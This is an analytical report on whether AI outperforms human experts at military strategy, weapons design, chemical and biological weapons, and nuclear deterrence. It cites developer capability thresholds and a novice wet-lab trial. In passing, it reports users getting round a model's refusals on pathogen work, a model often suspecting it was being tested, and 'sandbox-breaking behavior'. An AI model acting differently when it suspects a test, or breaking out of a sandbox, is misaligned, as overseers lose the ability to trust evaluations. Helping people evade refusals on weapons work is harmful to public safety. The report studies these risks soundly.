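Weisiger adds that an AI system might have blind spots that an enemy could exploit, and that no amount of intelligence makes it easy to break through a well-prepared defence. He considers cyber operations the most likely exception, though disconnecting vital systems from outside networks would limit the damage.

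He also notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan despite having plenty of military power. Those failures suggest that a better strategist would be most useful in deciding whether to go to war and with what aim. An adviser who foresaw them and persuaded a president to choose a smaller aim or stay out would have been more useful than one who found a cleverer way to take Baghdad.

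### Who decides what the island is worth?

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) makes an economic case against AI strategists. When one thing becomes cheaper, the things people use with it often become more valuable. Machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, which raises the value of good data and clear judgement, and both may be scarce in war. Judgement here means deciding how to act in line with goals and values, according to Georgia Tech's account of the paper.

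Suppose a blockade would cost the government 500 lives and an invasion 6,000, and that the rival is equally likely to have stockpiled or fortified. The blockade then has a 50% chance of success and the invasion 70%. Let V be the number of deaths the government would accept to be certain of getting the island back. Invasion is the better choice if

0.7V − 6,000 > 0.5V − 500,

which means V must be above 27,500. Now suppose AI finds evidence that raises the chance of a stockpile to 75%. The blockade's prospects fall to 40%, the invasion's rise to 80%, and the threshold drops to 13,750. A government that would accept 20,000 deaths should change its plan. One that would accept only 10,000 should still choose the blockade on the same forecast.

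| Part of the decision | Fact or value? | When could anyone score a prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Ships needed to close the ports | Fact | Partly in advance, through exercises |
| How long the rival's supplies will last | Fact | During a blockade |
| Whether neutral merchant ships will turn back | Fact | During a blockade |
| Whether a landing would succeed | Fact | After an invasion |
| Whether the rival would widen the war | Fact | Only for the option chosen |
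| How many lives the island is worth | Value | Never |
| Whether enemy and civilian deaths count equally | Value | Never |
| How much risk of a wider war to accept | Value | Never |

AI could become better than people at every factual question in the table. It can't beat them at the value questions in the same sense, because those have no agreed answer to measure against. Somebody therefore has to choose, and although people aren't necessarily wise about values, citizens may reasonably want that person to be answerable to them.

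The weak point in Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is that much of what officials call judgement is prediction. A minister who judges that a rival will give up by spring is making a forecast, and AI may make a better one. AI could also help leaders see their own values more clearly, for example by showing them that they refused to accept a similar number of deaths the year before. Even if judgement becomes more valuable, people may not remain the best source of all of it.

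Goldfarb and Lindsay are more convincing about what an enemy would do. In their abstract, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they predict that data and judgement will become attractive targets. The rival could send empty tankers to the island so that the shipping records showed a stockpile that didn't exist. A government that trusted its AI would then invade fortified beaches with a 50% chance of success, instead of mounting a blockade with a 70% chance.

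### A fair test of strategic skill

Before play began, the organisers of a fair test would write down each side's aims, the losses it would accept and how much it feared a wider war. Otherwise the judges might favour whichever player shared their own priorities.

In a test of whether AI surpasses humans at strategy, the human side should be a team of experienced strategists with time to argue and revise their plans. The team and the AI would get the same information, some of it false, and face opponents who had studied their earlier games. Players would need to be able to bargain, bring in allies and settle for less than victory. Several umpires who didn't know which side was the AI would score the result against the written aims.

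If AI won 60% of evenly matched contests, such a test would need about 200 games to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from a 50% win rate at the usual 5% significance level. At a week per game, one human team would be busy for nearly four years. A practical version would use many short games and a few long ones, with several human teams.

Games should also be paired with forecasts about real decisions. Whenever a government faced a serious choice, an AI and a human staff could each write sealed predictions of every option's consequences. Analysts could later score the predictions for the option the government chose. After some years, they could tell which side had predicted consequences better, though only for the kinds of options governments choose.

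A third group of players, human strategists advised by AI, would show whether people can make use of the AI's advice. Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI-enabled command systems redistribute thinking across people and machines, so testing either alone would miss much of how armed forces will use these systems. War on the Rocks describes a related problem in which commanders carry out an AI system's possibly brilliant strategies without understanding them.

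Given the persuasion experiments, organisers could also mix some deliberately bad plans, argued just as fluently and with as many facts, in with the AI's recommendations and count how often the strategists rejected them.

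## Can AI design better conventional and nuclear weapons than engineers?

A weapon is easier to judge than a strategy, because engineers can build it and see whether it works. AI already helps them design lighter parts and develop simple vehicles faster, and the American nuclear weapons laboratories have used it to design a flight test vehicle within months. But no public evidence shows AI designing a better complete weapon than engineers can, or a new kind of weapon. Design is also only an early step towards a weapon that troops can use, and AI has shortened the later steps much less.

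### The design loop

AI-assisted design usually works as a loop. A program generates many candidates, and a surrogate model gives each one a quick, approximate score. A slower, detailed physics simulation checks the best of them. Engineers then build and test a few, use the results to correct the surrogate model and the simulation, and start again.

Suppose a team wants an airframe for a small survey drone that can stay in the air as long as possible. The program proposes 100,000 shapes, and the surrogate scores each in two seconds, which takes 2.3 days in total on one computer. The team simulates the best 100 at six hours each, which takes 25 days. It then spends six weeks building three airframes and two weeks flying them. The loop takes about 83 days.

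With 100 computers, the scoring would take 33 minutes and the simulations six hours, but the loop would still last just over 56 days, and no amount of computing could bring it below 56. But if a 3D printer cut the building time from six weeks to one, the loop would take about three weeks, and the team could complete 17 loops a year instead of six.

The slow simulation is there because a search through 100,000 candidates also finds the surrogate's biggest mistakes. If a design scores x minutes above the average, its real advantage will on average be

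x · σ_d² / (σ_d² + σ_e²),

where σ_d is the spread in real quality between designs and σ_e is the spread of the surrogate's errors, assuming both follow a bell curve. When the two spreads are equal, a design that scores 60 minutes above average will really be about 30 minutes better. The simulation has errors too, and only the flights can reveal them.

### Parts, engines and materials

The best published comparison with human designers concerns spacecraft parts. Generous and colleagues cite NASA, whose engineers use AI to design brackets and frames with strange, bony shapes. NASA said in 2023 that these parts could weigh up to two-thirds less than conventional ones. Ryan McClelland, the engineer behind them, said their stresses were almost ten times lower than those in parts designed by an expert.

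Those are large gains, although NASA was measuring its own work. Brackets also suit the design loop unusually well because engineers understand how metal carries a load and can simulate it with little computing power. People still decided where the bracket had to attach and how much it had to hold.

In 2024, the company LEAP 71 test-fired a small rocket engine that its program Noyron had designed. The company said that the design took less than two weeks and that the engine worked on its first firing. Noyron relies mainly on engineering rules that people wrote into it, so this was a success for automated design more than for machine learning. The test showed that the engine worked, but not that it was better than one a good engineer would have designed. Firms that sell AI-designed drones rarely publish comparisons with engineers' designs either.

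New materials could matter more than new shapes, since armour and hypersonic missiles depend on what their materials can withstand. Generous and colleagues cite a study of researchers' networks, which found that important materials discoveries came more than 50% later on average, and in some cases more than a decade later, when the people who knew the relevant ideas were several contacts apart. A model trained on the literature of every field might connect such ideas sooner. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* sets the as yet unmet goal of using AI to cut the time from discovering a material to selling a product from "many years to decades" to "months to a few years".

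### The nuclear laboratories

The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so its laboratories rely heavily on simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) reports that the laboratories' surrogate models run up to 1,000 times faster than direct simulation, with limited loss of accuracy. At the maximum speedup, a designer could evaluate 50,000 options in the time needed for 50 direct simulations.

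The same strategy describes a shortage of real data. AI models may need tens of thousands to millions of training examples, but the laboratories have relatively few full-scale experiments and a limited number of old underground tests. They plan to train models partly on simulation output. A model trained this way will reproduce any error in the simulation. Ahrens and colleagues would restrict AI in high-consequence decisions to validated solutions, or keep a person in the loop, until they can establish how far to trust the models.

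The laboratories can run tests in fusion research. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers compress a tiny capsule of fuel until it releases fusion energy. In December 2022, a shot there became the first anywhere to release more energy than the lasers had delivered. Researchers at the facility later reported that a deep-learning model had predicted about a 74% chance of this beforehand. The forecast was useful, but one success isn't enough to confirm the 74% figure.

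The facility set its current record in April 2025, when lasers delivering 2.08 megajoules produced 8.6 megajoules. That was about 70% more than the 5 megajoules produced in an earlier test of the same target design. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2026) attributes the improvement to a higher-quality target and better laser delivery.

AI has yet to show that it can invent a fusion experiment that works. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that set up, run and analyse fusion simulations, but they achieved ignition only in simulation. Los Alamos has trained a language model called Prospero on 1.3 million fusion documents and tested it on 450 expert-reviewed questions. As of April 2026, the lab still only planned to have Prospero design a novel experiment, which scientists would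 then carry out. Radha Bahukutumbi, the physicist in charge, told Gibson (2026), in *When AI meets fusion*, that this would be the "ultimate test".

#### The Genesis Mission and Aires Tide

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform, called the Genesis Mission. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for AI agents that explore possible designs and for a review of robotic laboratories and factories that AI could direct. It gave the department 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version. The department started with 26 scientific challenges and later announced an expansion to 33, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*.

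Its first showpiece was Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) describes a process very close to the design loop above. Engineers entered the specifications, an AI model produced thousands of options, and supercomputer simulations narrowed them down. The engineers and the model then refined the remaining designs, and people made the final choice. Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which develops and builds American warheads.

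NNSA (2026) claims that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia, one of the laboratories involved, reports a smaller gain in speed. According to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026), the work took five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, instead of the usual two years or so, which is nearly five times faster. Neither figure includes preparing the AI model, which an industry team spent most of a year loading onto a secure computer at Los Alamos.

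Some of the saving also came from 3D printing. The printer made the whole body in less than six days, as seven pieces nested inside one another. In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said that standard manufacturing "would take us forever". He also said that AI ran the simulations, compared the results and gave engineers a range of options, so they no longer had to set up each case by hand. The laboratories could measure AI's contribution by giving a second team the same specifications and printer, but no AI.

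In flight tests, the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at 32,000 feet and recovered one. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 metres a second, whereas the warhead of a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000. The drops showed that the vehicle could fly steadily and collect data, but couldn't show whether it would survive re-entry. Sandia calls the vehicle a concept demonstrator that is not meant for production.

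### A better design or a new kind of weapon?

These designs all improve on things engineers already knew how to build. NASA's brackets do the same job as older brackets, and Aires Tide is a new version of a familiar test vehicle. Williams says its principal designer was a machine, but he also notes that it isn't a weapon. AI has not designed a novel weapon in any public case. Autonomous drones may count as a new class of weapon, but people designed them, and AI only helps to fly them.

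In November 2025, Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos said they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They are more likely than most people to hear of one, but they warn that a country with such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret. They guess that rivals are already using AI agents to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of possible military breakthroughs a week, or soon will be. They offer no direct evidence for this guess, and they use it to argue for a large new computing facility at their own laboratories.

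The design loop is better at improving existing kinds of weapon than inventing new ones. A surrogate model's scores become less reliable as designs depart from those it learned from. People also have to decide which options the loop searches and how it scores them. A loop set up in 1910 to improve battleships would have tried thicker armour and bigger guns. It would not have produced an aircraft carrier unless someone had included aircraft among the options and scored designs on their ability to sink ships from beyond the range of guns.

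Language models could weaken the second limit, because they can suggest an unfamiliar approach in words before anyone has defined a set of shapes to search. Most of these suggestions will be bad. If one idea in 10,000 works, a team needs to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. Those checks would cost $30,000 in total if each took a dollar of computing, but $30 billion if each required a $1 million field trial.

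AI is therefore most likely to invent something new where a trusted simulation already covers unfamiliar designs. New code for breaking into networks meets that condition much better than a new type of warhead does. A laboratory could also use a cheap simulation to discard most ideas and save its field trials for the rest, but the simulation might reject a good idea because it gets the physics wrong.

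### From a design to a fielded force

A finished design still has to go through several stages before it changes what an army can do. Testers check whether it works in heat, cold and mud, and against enemy countermeasures. An authority then certifies that it is safe and reliable. Factories have to produce it in quantity, troops have to learn to use and repair it, and commanders have to develop a doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with it.

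In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that major American weapon capabilities take more than 12 years on average to deliver. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that this may be an underestimate, because some programmes had not updated their schedules after delays. Nuclear weapons are slow even by that standard. Modest changes to an existing warhead typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the new W93 warhead was due to enter development engineering in October 2026 and production in the mid-2030s.

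Certification is slow partly for statistical reasons. If every test succeeds, engineers need n successes to be 95% confident that a weapon works at least a fraction R of the time, where

Rⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Demonstrating 90% reliability takes 29 tests, and demonstrating 99% takes 299. Williams puts the cost of a nuclear flight test vehicle at $1 million to $2 million, so 299 of them would cost roughly $300 million to $600 million, excluding the missiles to carry them. Engineers avoid testing on that scale by testing components separately and relying on simulations, but then they need evidence that the simulations are right.

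Cheaper test vehicles could therefore help more than faster design. Williams suggests that if the laboratories built the vehicles in-house, they might be able to run ten times as many flight tests for the same money. They would also depend less on the armed forces' crowded test schedule. But cheap vehicles only help if they can survive the conditions that the engineers need to measure.

AI is also starting to help with paperwork. Engineers at Sandia are developing an assistant that finds missing values and formatting mistakes in part definitions. These small errors can slip through a quality review and delay production of a part that is otherwise ready. Another tool will flag sensitive information before a file goes to the classification office. Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence* (2026) says this tool will speed up the official review without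 replacing it. By catching such problems early, the tools may save more time than their modest purpose suggests.

Production is harder to speed up. Ahrens and colleagues say production and certification are among the longest tasks in the nuclear complex, which often needs small numbers of unusual parts whose failure could be catastrophic. They suggest using AI to spot defects, much as doctors use it to read scans. But the complex also needs new buildings. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that NNSA's major construction projects were $4.8 billion over budget and a combined 30 years behind schedule, up from nine years in its previous assessment. Management problems, suppliers and rising costs all contributed.

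Poor training and doctrine can waste a good weapon. In 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, and many had better armour and guns, but it spread most of them among its infantry, and few had good radios. AI simulators could let crews practise before the first vehicle leaves the factory, and planners could use wargames to test ways of using it. No published measurement shows that these methods get a new weapon into effective use sooner.

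The table shows how much each of these steps matters in a 12-year programme. The division into steps is invented, and real steps overlap. In the first scenario, AI makes only design five times faster, which is roughly the speedup Sandia gives for all the work on Aires Tide. In the second, AI also halves the time for testing and certification. In the third, every step is five times faster.

| Step | Best public evidence that AI saves time | Years now | Faster design only | Faster testing and certification too | Every step five times faster |
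|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Good for parts and simple vehicles | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Prototypes and testing | Some, mixed with gains from 3D printing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Certification | Plans and early projects | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Production | Plans and early projects | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Training and doctrine | No measured saving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 12 | 10.4 | 7.9 | 2.4 |

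Public evidence supports something close to the first scenario for complex weapons, and perhaps the second for simple ones. Even if design were instant, ten of the 12 years would remain.

### Could automation compress the whole path?

People who expect a much bigger change argue that AI will go beyond design. The Department of Energy wants to combine the design, automated testing and approval of materials for nuclear weapons in one process. Robotic laboratories would run experiments day and night, send the results back to the models and assemble the evidence for certification. The department expects such a system to reduce the need for extensive testing and to cut one development task from months to days. The Department of Energy's *AI* goes further, suggesting that it "may be possible to drastically reduce the time to field a new weapon system".

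Early signs of this have appeared outside weapons work. In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, Oscar Hernandez, a scientist at the lab, said that AI had cut some tuning of supercomputer software from months or even years to days. Experts still have to test and review the code. NIST, the American standards agency, has started a project that aims to use AI to increase drone production tenfold in two years. Success would be much stronger evidence than Aires Tide, because it would show AI speeding up a factory.

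History also suggests that a programme can take less than 12 years. The US Navy's Polaris missile went on its first submarine patrol in 1960, about four years after the programme began. Much of the delay in modern programmes comes from passing work between organisations, and AI could help with that. Turner said that one challenge with Aires Tide was getting laboratories in different places to share design files, rather than the engineering.

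The opposing view is that physical work will still limit how quickly new weapons can be built. The order that launched the Genesis Mission compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But more than 90% of the Manhattan Project's spending went on factories and the production of nuclear material, rather than on developing and building the bombs. Even with a perfect design on the first day, most of that work would have remained. Robots could eventually build such factories faster, but someone would first have to build the robots, the power supply and the machines that make their parts.

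Current programmes support the sceptics. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the first flight of Sentinel, the new American land-based nuclear missile, has slipped four years to March 2028. GAO's *Additional Actions Needed to Plan for Science, Technology, and Engineering Facilities* (2026) describes an internal NNSA plan from 2024 that lists 46 investments in scientific and test facilities over 20 years. AI can help schedule that construction, but concrete still has to set and inspectors still have to visit. Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat or vibration, but they can't be sure that a part treated this way for six months will behave like one that has spent 20 years in a silo.

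The sceptics are probably right about warheads, missiles and submarines for at least the next decade, unless a government accepts much less testing, as a frightened one might, especially in a war. The optimists have a much stronger case for cheap drones. In Ukraine, manufacturers already change their designs within weeks, and soldiers report quickly on what works. A drone that fails one time in five can still be worth using, so its makers don't need 299 successful tests. Software can be changed even faster, since an army can send a better targeting program to thousands of drones overnight.

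The W93 warhead will eventually help show whether AI shortens the whole process leading to production. If it does, NNSA should be able to start production earlier than the mid-2030s without dropping any of the planned tests.

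## Could AI help create new chemical or biological weapons?

AI models have proposed thousands of molecules that they predicted would be poisonous, and scientists have built working viruses from AI designs, though only ones that infect bacteria. There is no public evidence that AI has helped anyone make a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treats its leading models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but not as able to replace the rare specialists needed to make new ones.

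If AI helps an undergraduate make an agent that a state laboratory produced decades ago, more people can do what experts already could. That would be dangerous, but AI would exceed the experts only if it helped them create an agent nobody has made.

Beginners would mostly seek known agents, while creating new ones is a longer-term worry and would take highly trained teams. Experts in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which draws on the Guardian, say the more immediate risk comes from organisations that already have good laboratories. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London explains there that AI amplifies these organisations' expertise but doesn't remove the need for it.

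### What AI has designed so far

In 2022 Lentzos and researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported misusing a model that normally searched for medicines. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons and many were new, but the researchers did not make any of them.

The demonstration showed that AI can produce candidates with little effort, but it did not show how many would work. The scores were predictions, with the same risk of errors among the top candidates as in airframe design. A toxicity score also does not indicate whether a chemist could make the molecule.

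In research first made public in 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose complete virus genomes. They physically tested about 300 designs, and 16 became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that this was the first time generative AI had helped compose a complete, working genome. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) points out that these viruses do not infect humans.

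No human designers competed against the model, but people had mostly altered natural genomes piece by piece, so the result is some evidence that AI can exceed experts at this kind of design. A success rate of about 5% is good enough when failed designs waste little time or money, and bacteria grow so fast that researchers soon know whether a design works. Nobody can safely or legally run a similar test of how a new virus spreads between people, and experiments on cells or animals are imperfect substitutes, so an AI system would have far less reliable feedback to learn from.

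Researchers also reported in 2025 that the software that companies use to screen DNA orders missed some AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins, and that an update caught most of them.

The best comparison with human specialists comes from a harmless puzzle that the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Participants study measurements of some genetic sequences, predict how other sequences will score, and propose better ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model's predictions beat the 90th-percentile human score, with one of its eight attempts beating every human, and that its designs scored above the 75th percentile.

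Those are strong results against good opponents, though the humans were told to spend no more than three hours on the puzzle. The puzzle also doesn't reveal what the sequences do, so it tests data analysis more than knowledge of biology. Anthropic treats success on it as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model can design new biological sequences.

### The trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Nobody knew whether such a model could help a beginner do laboratory work.

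*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked without guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave about half of them only the internet, and the rest the internet plus leading language models with their safety filters off.

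Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and a larger share got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

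The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the whole sequence. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the team that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

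The result is also a poor guide to the models of 2026. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. Better models could give correct advice even if users still lacked hands-on skill. Users may also get better at working with the models. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

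The trial is even less relevant to new weapons, because its participants were beginners following a known procedure. An expert can ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong.

### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic and OpenAI each set one threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one that covers new weapons, but their higher thresholds measure different things.

| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the model makes possible |
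|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining, and using, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, High | People with basic technical training | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Developing a new weapon with catastrophic potential, from design to use |
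| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert creates a highly dangerous new threat, or the model and its equipment make a regulated or new one without human intervention |

A model could cross the CB-2 threshold just by matching the best specialists, because the test is whether it can replace one. OpenAI's Critical level comes closer to testing whether a model exceeds experts, since a model can reach it by enabling an expert to create something new. But a model could also reach that level by automating the production of a known agent.

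OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since 2025. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating was for cyber operations.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic said this judgment was much less clear than its judgments of earlier models. It also placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September.

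Both parts of the June judgement can be true, because a model can save an expert team months of work without replacing its best member. But the judgement depends on how Anthropic words the CB-2 threshold. An earlier version focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new wording seems to raise the threshold, although Anthropic calls it a clarification, and the June judgement would have been harder to defend under the old wording.

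Anthropic asked specialists to work through imagined attacks with Mythos 5.1 and score its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant the help would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

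The reviewers rarely saw an idea they considered new, and the model kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. It also dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its mistakes took considerable expertise to catch, which is a serious weakness in a substitute for an expert. When a group of Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent with the model's help, reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible.

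In a more worrying exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, while the biologists on the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. If the same were true of weapons, a state could manage with fewer rare experts. But five teams is a tiny sample, and they produced only plans, without any laboratory results.

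### Who checks the verdict

Developers mostly judge their own models. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards. Anthropic has outside specialists run or grade some tests, but it decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The verdict depends on so few specialists that it could change if the company chose different ones, as the chemists' scores suggest. The specialists also used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had no safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the finished model's, and acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence in the result.

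Harvard's Belfer Center describes company frameworks as useful but not standardised, and vulnerable to competitive pressure. It also says the United States has no comprehensive federal system requiring outside audits or reviews before release. Hindustan Times reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab could provide much-needed expertise, but its assessments of those companies' models would be more convincing if it depended less on their money.

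A company has commercial reasons to avoid a rating that would force it to restrict a product, but it has a legal reason to disclose dangers when it sells shares. Anthropic said in its October 2026 filing for a share offering that its most capable models had shown capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance" to people seeking such weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026). That is consistent with CB-1 and doesn't imply that a model has crossed CB-2.

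Outside testers from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design examined a later model, the one behind Mythos 5.2, before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, the model suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested. Anthropic concedes that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

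Even a correct verdict is little use if the safeguards are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

### From a design to a weapon

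As with conventional weapons, most of the work comes after the design. Somebody has to produce the agent, confirm that it works, keep it effective in storage and deliver it. Much of this requires tacit skill, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, yet its biological attacks failed. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it might have.

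Suppose a project has five stages, from design to delivery, and a group has an independent 50% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing the whole project is about 3%. If AI made the design stage certain to succeed, that chance would rise only to about 6%. If AI instead raised the chance of completing each stage to 90%, the overall chance would rise to about 59%. General advice and troubleshooting across the whole project could therefore matter more than help with the design alone.

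A state is more likely to succeed because it can hire experienced staff, build facilities and repeat failed work. It may gain less from AI's help with routine tasks, but it is best able to turn an unusual design into a real weapon.

Robotic laboratories could eventually reduce the need for tacit skill. But *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, reports no public evidence so far that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent.

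### Would a state want one?

Almost all states have joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and they have military as well as moral reasons to obey them. A contagious disease acts slowly and can spread back to the attacker's own people. Chemical weapons depend on the weather, and well-equipped troops can protect themselves. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological programme after signing the ban, so signing a treaty is weak evidence of what a government wants.

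Recent evidence about users' intentions is ambiguous. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". In five cases, according to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), users hid their countries while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Some also found ways around the model's restrictions after it refused their requests. This behavior is suspicious, but Digi24 notes that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, and the cases don't establish that any government was seeking a weapon.

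Governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by restricting information and materials, but they mostly cannot block a state programme and have to deter it, according to an analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Deterrence requires the victim to know who attacked. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns AI could design agents that existing methods cannot trace to an attacker, though the commission also thinks AI can improve those methods.

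In the earlier deterrence formula, an attack looks worthwhile if sG > pC. Here, p is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker multiplied by the chance that the victim then retaliates. If those chances are 90% and 80%, p is 72%. If a new agent cuts the chance of identification to 30%, p falls to 24%.

That would still deter the attacker in the earlier example, who needed p to be below 10%. But a covert poisoning that is certain to succeed might offer a gain of 5 against a threatened loss of only 15. That attacker needs p to be below 33%, so the new agent would make the attack look worthwhile.

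A hard-to-trace agent would therefore weaken deterrence most against small, deniable attacks. States already use known chemical agents for such attacks, as in the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Syria's former government used chemical weapons more openly, but against rebels and civilians who could do little to retaliate.

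## Could AI make nuclear retaliation unreliable?

Nuclear deterrence works as long as some of a country's weapons would survive a first strike and still reach the attacker. AI could help an attacker find submarines and missile trucks, delay the order to retaliate, and shoot down any missiles the victim launched. No public evidence shows that any state can yet do all this reliably against Russia, China or the United States. A large and sudden lead in AI might make it possible, and governments that fear such a strike may take dangerous precautions long before then.

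Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike, a counterforce attack that leaves its victim unable to retaliate effectively, is physically possible but has been too expensive. The attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, hit the silos before their missiles launched, and stop anything that survived. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, so the leading country could attempt all of this at once.

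Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are less worried. They think that second-strike forces will probably survive AI but that the effort to protect them could set off an arms race. They made this case in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and defended it in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

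Suppose a country has n launchers, and the attacker has an independent probability q of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is qⁿ, and the average number of survivors is n(1 − q). For 200 launchers, the results are:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Less than one in a billion | 20 |
| 99% | 13% | 2 |
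| 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 |

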